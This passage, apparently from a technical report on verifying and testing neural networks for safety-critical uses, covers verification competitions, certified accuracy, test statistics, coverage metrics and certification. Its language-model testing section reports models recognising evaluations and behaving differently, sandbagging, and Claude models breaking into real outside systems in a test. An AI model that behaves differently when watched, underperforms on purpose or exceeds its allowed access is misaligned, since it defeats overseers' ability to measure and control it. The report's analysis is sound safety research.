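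The total also gives more weight to benchmarks with many instances. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and its two networks have about 4,000 parameters each. The winner solved all 1,080, and without them its share of solved instances falls from 94% to 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, decided 1,551 instances, nearly half of the total, by looking for counterexamples and computing linear bounds without branching.

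Results vary widely between individual benchmarks, which the total does not show. On 45 instances with networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any property, though the winner found 36 counterexamples. The organisers also turned 3-SAT formulas into networks, and the winner solved all 100 of these instances. The formulas had at most 100 variables, which may be too few for the problem's worst-case difficulty to appear.

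### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is a better measure of progress. It is the share of unfiltered test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

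Three of the networks appear below. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so "2/255" means every value may change by up to 2.

| Images and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
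| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from images for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere within the permitted range. In the first row, these images account for 10.92 of the 17.5 percentage points, and images that the verifier couldn't decide account for the other 6.58. In the second row, undecided images account for less than a tenth of the gap. A perfect verifier would therefore raise these figures only modestly, and any further improvement would have to come from better training.

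Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Networks trained without regard to robustness classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The networks here classify 83.54% correctly when trained to withstand a change that most people wouldn't notice, and 57.19% when trained to withstand a larger one.

A wider version of the first network got 85.37% of the images right but had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. If all of those are robust, the wider network is robust on 74.61% of images, while the narrower one can't exceed 72.62%. The wider network may be the better one, but nobody can currently prove it in a reasonable amount of computing time. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out 2,994 times. At 1,000 seconds each, that is nearly five weeks of computing on one machine.

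### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with about 70,000 parameters, and take images of 32 by 32 pixels. The winner proved 123 of their 200 properties, which allowed every colour value to change by up to 1/255.

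Attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU layers, which explains part of the difference between the VGG16 and vision transformer results. But the comparison isn't fair, because the vision transformer benchmark excludes easy cases, while some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but it can behave quite simply when almost all of its input stays fixed.

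The number of inputs that can vary often matters more for verification than the number of parameters, as the theory of exact verification suggests. In one benchmark, the networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools decided all 32 instances. In another, one network generates a picture of the road ahead from five numbers, and a second network estimates the distance to the car in the picture. These pairs have up to 68 million parameters, and the winning tool decided 20 of 21 instances.

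Memory still limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the usual implementations of CROWN and similar methods have to keep the network's weights and the slopes of the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. They adapt two techniques used to train large models, which spread this data over several processors. This removes one obstacle to verifying larger networks but doesn't make the bounds any tighter.

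Many of the most useful proofs concern networks of modest size. Collins Aerospace submitted three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay within a stated range when the sensor readings do, and others require it to move in the right direction when a reading changes. Seven tools decided all 62 instances. A benchmark about electricity grids requires that a network's proposed settings not violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. The winner proved this property in 62 of 69 cases and found counterexamples in six.

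### Networks in control of a machine

A proof about one decision by a neural network doesn't show that the machine it controls will stay safe over time, because each output changes the machine's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A verifier for this closed loop has to combine the network with equations for the physical system.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), covers a friendly competition on this problem, in which researchers applied four tools to 12 systems. One system is similar to the toy brake. A car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 units each sets the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The verifier has to prove that, for five seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following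 car travels in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres in total at the starting speed.

The verifier starts with the range of possible positions and speeds. It bounds the network's output for that range, uses the equations of motion to bound where both cars could be a tenth of a second later, and repeats this 50 times. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the range for the next, so a loose bound that would be harmless for one decision can make the proof fail over 50 steps. This helps explain why the networks are small and the starting ranges narrow. The car's initial speed, for example, may vary only from 30 to 30.2.

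Another of the systems is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It gives a new instruction every second, using one of nine networks depending on the previous instruction. The rule is that the aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time. This is much closer to what passengers care about than a rule on a single instruction. The verifier also has to allow for several ways the pilot might follow each instruction.

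One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts the controls continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different system. Sasaki and colleagues call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key open challenge.

Some proofs cover a system's behavior for all future time. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve, the verifier must prove or disprove that a system that starts in a safe region never leaves it, for every state within stated bounds. Several tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

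A similar benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone. Two tools decided all 80 instances, proving 68 of them. To keep the problem simple, the benchmark uses a second ReLU network to approximate the drone's motion. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

### What researchers have proved about language models

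Until recently, verification of language models mostly covered components attached to them. In safeNLP, a language model turns sentences into vectors of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated versions with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their vectors. A verifier then checks whether the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved that it does for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

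Neither result fully applies to real sentences. A counterexample might be a point in the box that matches no sentence, and a reworded question could fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, so an error in its vectors would go unnoticed.

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had moved on to complete language models, though old and small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that covers all of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that predicts the next token from a list of 50,257. The method is meant to prove that slight shifts in the numbers representing the input don't change the top-scoring token. Its tests used 50 samples for each size of shift. The method also handled a model with 4.4 million parameters that classifies short texts as positive or negative, on inputs of eight tokens.

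Other work aims at better bounds. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses adjustable bounds to prove robustness in many cases where earlier methods fail, and its advantage over them grows as networks get deeper. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models one layer at a time, using zonotopes. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

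A different approach replaces the language model with something simpler. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time. The automaton multiplies the weights along each possible path through its states, then adds up the products. Computer scientists have long had methods for comparing and checking such machines.

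The conversion starts with a large table, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. If the table's structure is simple enough (mathematically, if its rank is low), a small automaton can reproduce it. But even with beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, a table for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about six quintillion entries. The method also covers only transformers with one layer, and Agarwal and colleagues haven't yet tried it on a real one.

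Verifying a language model as a black box is impractical, because a verifier that doesn't use the model's structure has to try every input to prove something about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of length ten.

The verified networks are much smaller than the models people use. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2, and people now give language models whole books as input. The verified properties are also far from what users want. A small change to the numbers that represent a token usually corresponds to no change in the text, because the representations of different tokens lie some distance apart. A proof that such a change doesn't alter GPT-2's next token rules out one kind of instability, but it doesn't show that the token is true, harmless or sensible. It also covers only one token, while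 a useful answer contains hundreds.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car's camera system detects every pedestrian. Written as a specification, this is

for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian".

The second half is easy to check, but checking the first half requires a formula over pixels, which nobody has. If someone had such a formula, the car could use it instead of the network.

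Researchers therefore prove local robustness instead. For a CIFAR-10 image and a permitted change of 2/255, a single proof can cover about 10^2147 images, far more than testing could cover. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of that size, and a new photograph will almost certainly not be a near-copy of any in the test set. A certified accuracy of 66.04% is thus an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on new images of the same kind, not a guarantee that the network will classify any particular new image correctly.

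Some benchmarks use more realistic changes. In MetaRoom, the images are those that a camera would record if it moved or turned slightly. The winner decided 99 of 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Other benchmarks use a second network to generate the images, as in the example with the road ahead. That allows much larger changes, but the proof covers only images that the second network can produce, so it excludes pedestrians in wheelchairs, for example, if the network never generates them.

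Even if a verifier could check a decision tree quickly, replacing the network with one wouldn't close this gap, because there would still be no rule about pedestrians to check. Engineers can prove meaningful rules about the ACAS Xu networks, even though these are much harder to verify than a tree. Whether a useful specification exists depends on the task and its inputs, not on the model family.

This argument leaves out one advantage of readable models, which is that people can sometimes recognise a bad rule even if they couldn't have written a specification that excludes it. For example, doctors distrusted a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. But this works only if the inputs mean something to the reader, and single pixels don't.

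### Hopes for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs could eventually cover much more capable AI systems. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The cruise-control problem has the same three parts on a small scale: equations for the two cars, a rule about the gap and a tool that combines them.

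The proposal doesn't necessarily require anyone to verify an enormous network, because a powerful AI system could instead design a small controller or write an ordinary program, along with a proof that it is safe. A simple checker could then reject anything without a valid proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI system. AI could also do much of the tedious work of building models and tools. Vibecheck, one of the best verifiers, is modest evidence for this, since two people built it in two months with help from a programming tool.

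Critics doubt the other two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody has adequate models for the dangers that worry people most. The drone benchmark has the same weakness on a small scale, because its proofs depend on an approximation of how the drone flies. Specifications are also hard to write. If nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, defining harm to a person in terms of everything an AI system might do is surely much harder.

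Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact, because it can include generous margins for error and a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system when events depart from the model. This reply is reasonable for power grids, aircraft and factories, where engineers already have good equations and know which states to avoid. It is much less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the model would first need a mathematical account of how the assistant's answers affect readers, and nobody is close to having one.

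## What can testing show where proof is out of reach?

Testing can show that a model rarely fails under the conditions the tests cover, but not that failures are as rare as flight controls require or that there are none. These limits are the same for decision trees and neural networks. They matter more for large networks because an engineer can often prove what a small tree will do instead of relying on tests.

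### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car with the toy brake makes 1,000 emergency stops without a failure. If the brake fails with probability p each time and the stops are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. For p = 0.003 that is about 5%, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the brake fails less than 0.3% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure give the bound

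p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

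They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that makes one decision a month, because testers could run each decision in a tenth of a second and finish in 16 days. A flight controller makes at least ten decisions a second, so running its tests at that speed would save little time.

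Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse. By mid-2025 Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 100 million miles, so a commercial fleet can now approach 275 million. But those miles are driven after release, and each software update may mean that earlier miles no longer count.

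The 3/n rule applies to any kind of model, as long as the testers choose trials that are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use. A thousand stops on dry roads are no evidence about stopping on ice, and a thousand consecutive video frames are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

The rule also ignores anything the engineer knew beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock's analysis for this reason, since nobody builds a car without other reasons to think it safe. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the brake never fails and sees a 10% chance that its failure rate is one in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, her confidence that it never fails should rise to 99.4%. If she had started at 50%, it would rise only to 95%. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence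 after testing depends heavily on confidence before it. A proof of some property, or a model simple enough to read, can supply some of that earlier confidence.

### Searching for failures

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures, so testers often search for them deliberately. For a neural network, the usual search follows the gradient. It calculates how the score would change with each input, moves every input a small step in the harmful direction, brings the result back inside the permitted region if necessary, and repeats.

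The toy network from the discussion of verifiers has the score ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) − 0.05. At (0.6, 0.3), reducing the gap and raising the closing speed both lower the score. If each reading may be off by 0.15, a search that changes both readings by 0.05 at each step reaches a counterexample in three steps, at (0.45, 0.45), where the score is −0.05 and the car brakes. If the readings may be off by only 0.1, the search finds no counterexample, and in this case a verifier has shown that none exists.

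When a search for adversarial examples finds none, it is usually unclear whether the network is robust or the search was too weak. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defences against adversarial examples. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding random or non-differentiable steps. The researchers designed attacks to get around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had been published with tests that looked thorough.

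The gradient is useless for attacking tree ensembles because their output is flat between thresholds. An attacker needs another method, such as trying many small changes and keeping those that lower the score. An unsuccessful search can be misleading for trees too. In the earlier result on handwritten digits, an attack made a tree ensemble look about six times as robust as it was. A search can show that a model is unsafe and give an upper limit on its robustness, but only a proof can give a lower limit.

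### Checking answers without knowing the right one

A tester also has to know whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. To test on a million images, someone would have to label every one. Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids having to check each answer separately by comparing a program's answers for related inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but it must equal the sine of π − 0.7, so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug.

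In 2018 Yuchi Tian and colleagues used this idea on networks that steer a car from camera images. They blurred the images, changed the brightness, or added artificial rain and fog, none of which should change the steering angle much. Their tool, DeepTest, was run on three networks that had ranked highly in a public competition, and it found thousands of cases where the angle changed too much. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested the obstacle detector in Baidu's driving software by adding random laser points outside the area where the car would drive. In about a third of 1,000 tests, the software detected fewer obstacles inside that area after they added 1,000 points.

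The method works on any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Like local robustness, it can miss errors, because two consistent answers can both be wrong. The tester also has to judge how much the answer may change, since a careful driver might well steer differently in thick fog.

### Simulating rare events

Testers can create dangerous situations in simulation and use a technique called importance sampling to estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary use, without waiting for those situations to arise by chance. Suppose a car cuts in on an icy road on one trip in a million, and the brake fails in one of every 100 such cases. The failure rate is then one per 100 million trips. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, so a simulator that picked trips at random would need to run 9.6 billion of them. A simulator that produced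 only icy cut-ins would need 9,600, and the tester would count each failure as a millionth of a failure to account for how rarely icy cut-ins happen.

In general, if ordinary use produces situation x with probability p(x) and the simulator produces it with probability q(x), the estimate from N runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail.

Choosing q is hard because nobody knows in advance where the failures are. Adaptive methods start by simulating ordinary traffic, identify the runs that came closest to a crash, and then simulate more situations like those. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system on a simulated motorway this way in 2018 and needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than with random sampling. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the car to behave dangerously at critical moments, and reported evaluations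 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The two groups tested different systems, so their figures don't show which method is better.

With speedups of that size, testers could in theory come close to the rates that Butler and Finelli thought unreachable. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed probabilities. If icy cut-ins happen on one trip in 100,000 instead of the assumed one in a million, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. If the brake also fails when low sun dazzles the camera, and the simulator doesn't include sun, the estimate omits those failures. Gaps between the simulator and reality are a serious problem for a camera network, since small differences between real and artificial images can affect its answers.

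### Why code coverage says little about a network

Software testers have long judged whether they have tested enough by recording which lines of code and which branches their tests have run, and adding tests until few remain untested. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run, so covering more of the code gives more chances to find bugs. Full coverage doesn't prove a program correct, but a branch that no test has reached shows where testing is incomplete.

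Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The program that runs the network multiplies, adds and applies the same simple function over and over, and it runs the same lines whatever the input. Different inputs activate different units, but which ones they activate depends on the weights, which are data rather than code.

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, proposed counting units instead. Neuron coverage is

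number of units whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test ÷ number of units.

All 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three small networks, so measuring unit coverage at least detects something that code coverage misses. DeepXplore uses gradients to search for inputs that activate new units and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs.

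Neuron coverage can also be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every unit, and notes that failures can remain after coverage reaches 100%. A lower threshold makes full coverage easier. With a threshold of zero, a single test at (0.7, 0.3) fully covers the toy network because it activates both units. But that test does not show what happens at (0.45, 0.45), where neither unit is active and the car brakes.

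Researchers responded with finer measures, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several of them. One records the range of each unit's output during training, divides it into k sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the units that the tests push outside that range. A third adapts a rule from avionics and checks, for pairs of units in neighbouring layers, whether a change in the first unit can by itself change the second.

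### Does neuron coverage track faults?

A coverage measure is useful only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by modifying existing attack methods to reward activating a wider variety of units, which let them generate and compare sets of tests with more or less coverage. According to the summary in *D-Score* (2023), sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and pushed the network towards a narrower range of labels.

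Other studies used different methods and mostly agreed. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already compared 100 networks and reached the conclusion in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) measured how much coverage rose after adding either ordinary test images or adversarial examples that fooled the networks more than 98% of the time. The ordinary images raised neuron coverage and three other measures more, the opposite of what would be expected if coverage tracked faults. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) retrained a pedestrian detector on altered images that had made it perform much worse. In some runs, the images also had to raise coverage. Retraining improved the detector, but there was no sign that the coverage requirement helped.

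Some evidence is more favorable to coverage. In *NPC* (2022), researchers replaced 1% to 10% of a test set with inputs that the network got wrong. Coverage rose with the number of natural errors, but not always with the number of adversarial ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that gradient attacks find more faults than coverage-driven tests, but the coverage-driven tests found some faults that training on gradient attacks did not repair, so they may be worth running as a supplement. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) argued that measures based on units complement those based on the data.

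Most of these experiments used small image networks and adversarial examples, which are an unusual kind of fault. Still, after several years of work, nobody has shown that a network with 95% neuron coverage is safer than one with 60%, so a safety case that relied on a coverage figure would be weak.

A decision tree is much better suited to this kind of testing. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same answer, so a tree with 20 leaves needs only 20 tests, one per leaf, to reveal every answer it can give. The box of inputs that reach each leaf shows where the tree gives that answer. A reviewer still has to judge whether each answer is right throughout its box.

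This advantage mostly disappears in an ensemble. With 500 trees of 20 leaves each, every test reaches one leaf per tree, so as few as 20 tests could in principle reach all 10,000 leaves. But the ensemble's answer depends on the combination of leaves reached, and there are too many combinations to test. Testing every unit in a network has the same flaw if the tests don't cover the combinations of active units. The closest equivalent of a leaf in a ReLU network is a linear region, and a network with 50 units and ten inputs can have about 13 billion of those, as discussed under exact verification.

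### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses test results to attach a margin to each prediction rather than to measure how often a model is wrong. The margin is wide enough to contain the true answer a chosen share of the time.

Suppose a network estimates the gap to the car ahead from a camera image. An engineer compares its estimates with laser measurements on nine images that she kept out of training. The errors, in metres and sorted by size, are

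0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0.

For a 90% guarantee, she takes the largest of the nine, 2.0. If the network estimates a gap of 14 metres in a new image, the predicted interval is 12–16 metres. For an 80% guarantee, she takes the second largest, 1.4, and the interval shrinks to 12.6–15.4 metres.

The reasoning is simple. Together with the new image there are ten errors, and if all ten images come from the same source in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is the largest, and so falls outside the 90% interval, one time in ten. With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the rule is to take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Then

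probability that the interval contains the truth ≥ 1 − α.

This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to a linear model, a forest or a network with a billion weights. The guarantee is mathematically exact even if the model is bad. A bad model gets wide intervals, so interval width is a fair way to compare model families on the same task. For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of an interval.

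The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Examples drawn independently from the same source satisfy it. It fails under distribution shift, for example if the engineer collected all nine images in summer and the car is now driving through snow.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all situations. If a tenth of the driving is at night, intervals that contain the truth 95% of the time by day and 45% at night still average 90%. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual input without making further assumptions or returning uselessly wide intervals. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine calibration examples, there is a 13% chance that the intervals contain the truth less than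 80% of the time. With 1,000, they usually contain it between 88% and 92% of the time.

Conformal prediction also needs many examples to bound rare failures. With n examples, the smallest error rate for which it can give a finite interval is 1/(n + 1), so a one-in-a-billion guarantee would need about a billion examples. It is most useful where a system can act on uncertainty, for instance by braking early when the lower end of a distance interval is too short.

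### Testing general-purpose language models

Testing provides the main evidence about language models that answer questions or work through long tasks as agents. Existing proofs cover small changes to short inputs in old models, and nobody has a specification for a harmless answer. Developers instead give the model large sets of questions and tasks, and hire people or use other models to search for prompts that make it misbehave. They also build artificial situations in which it has a chance to deceive or to sabotage its work.

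Test results depend a good deal on how developers build the tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's November 2026 advice on this. Scores can change with details such as whether a question is multiple-choice and the order of the options. A model that refuses every question about suicide will do well on a test that counts refusals, although refusing to talk to someone in a crisis is a failure. A model that handles the first message well may also go wrong by the fifth, which a test with one question can't reveal.

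Companies now publish reports that combine such results into an argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe unnoticed misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is very unlikely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage rather than because tests had shown them to be well aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

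The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers say that they changed none of their conclusions. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), involved much more access and examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

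In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

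Every statistical argument from tests assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A language model can break this assumption in a way most models can't, because the text of a test may contain clues that it is a test, and the model may behave differently in response.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real conversations but never in a conversation that it recognises as a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. If a developer runs 30,000 tests, the model fails to recognise only 300 of them, so the developer has a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. In that case, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one in 10,000, ten times lower than the true rate. The developer should use 300 as n, but doesn't know that number. If the model recognised every test, the developer couldn't find the problem by running more tests.

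Conventional software can also behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars could detect official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and polluted less during them. Road measurements exposed the difference, and researchers later found the responsible code in the engine controller. A language model has no such code, and nobody can yet read its weights well enough to find an equivalent.

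Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's finding that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also distort the result by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This could weaken METR's conclusion, which rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities. However, a model in wide daily use would have to hide an ability from many people.

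Developers try to make tests more realistic and check what the model writes for signs that it recognises a test. Researchers at Anthropic found such signs in some runs of one set of tests and chose their main examples from runs without any. But a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it, so a lack of such signs is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. Developers can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, which requires monitoring it after release.

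Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a security test. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, and the model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. More realistic tests could make this mistake more likely, because they leave fewer differences between a real company's network and a simulated one.

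## How do engineers and regulators accept neural networks in safety-critical systems?

Engineers mostly get neural networks accepted by relying on them as little as possible. They give the network a narrow job, restrict the conditions in which it runs, and let simpler software overrule it when something looks wrong. Aviation regulators have so far been willing to consider trained models only where a failure would do limited harm. Most of their rules apply equally to networks and decision trees, though engineers can meet some of them with far less work if they use a small tree.

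### Why conventional certification fits poorly

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm. It sets 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and 26 for level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. Many of the extra objectives concern the program's internals. Engineers have to trace every requirement down to the code that implements it, trace the code back up to the requirements to find any code that no requirement calls for, and show that their tests have run all of the code.

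*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) calls the tracing objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning because neither a network's weights nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) adds that code coverage doesn't help either. Engineers therefore lose two of their usual ways of detecting unintended behaviour.

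Trained trees and linear models start with the same problem as neural networks. Khlaaf and Ryan write in *Verification of the learned model* that the design of a machine learning system determines how it learns but not what it learns. For example, no requirement specifies that the toy brake's tree should brake at a gap of 0.45 or less.

After a small decision tree has been trained, an engineer can read each of its rules, such as "brake if the gap is at most 0.45", as a low-level requirement. She can ask a braking expert whether the rule is sensible, then write it as ordinary code that she can trace and test like any other. The weights of a linear model are harder to judge one at a time, but she can prove rules about the whole model in a line of arithmetic. Neither approach is practical for an ensemble of 500 trees, which could have 9,500 thresholds to justify individually.

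### Limiting the conditions

Engineers usually start by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run. For a braking system that uses a neural network, this might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Engineers collect training and test data from across the domain, and the system hands over control when it leaves the domain.

If a network has few inputs, engineers can make its domain small enough to test completely. Cofer suggests rounding each input to a point in the training data, so that the network never receives an input it wasn't trained on. If the toy brake's training data forms a grid with a spacing of 0.01, there are 10,201 possible input combinations, and a computer can check them all in a moment. With five inputs there are about 10.5 billion combinations, and checking them takes about three hours at a million runs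 per second. With ten inputs it would take more than three million years. Rounding loses some precision, but where the method works, the choice of model family hardly matters, because any model then acts as a lookup table.

A camera's domain is harder to enforce, since no program can tell exactly from the pixels whether the car is still in "daylight, no snow". Engineers therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A detector that raises an alarm only when the network's confidence is low can miss some of them, because a network can produce high confidence scores for inputs unlike its training data.

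In 2017 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested detectors for unfamiliar images on small photographs, setting them to accept 95% of familiar images. A plain check of the network's confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, and their improved method missed 4.3%. These results are for one network and one pair of image collections, and unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data are harder to detect.

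Even the better result would mean too many false alarms for a car. At ten images per second, rejecting 5% of familiar images causes a false alarm every two seconds on average. To average one every ten hours, the detector could reject only one familiar image in 360,000, and it would then miss more of the unfamiliar ones. Trees need a detector too, since their output doesn't indicate whether an input is unfamiliar.

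### A simple controller that can take over

Another kind of monitor checks whether the situation is becoming dangerous, regardless of whether the input is familiar. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped lorry, and the backup controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared. From this speed it needs

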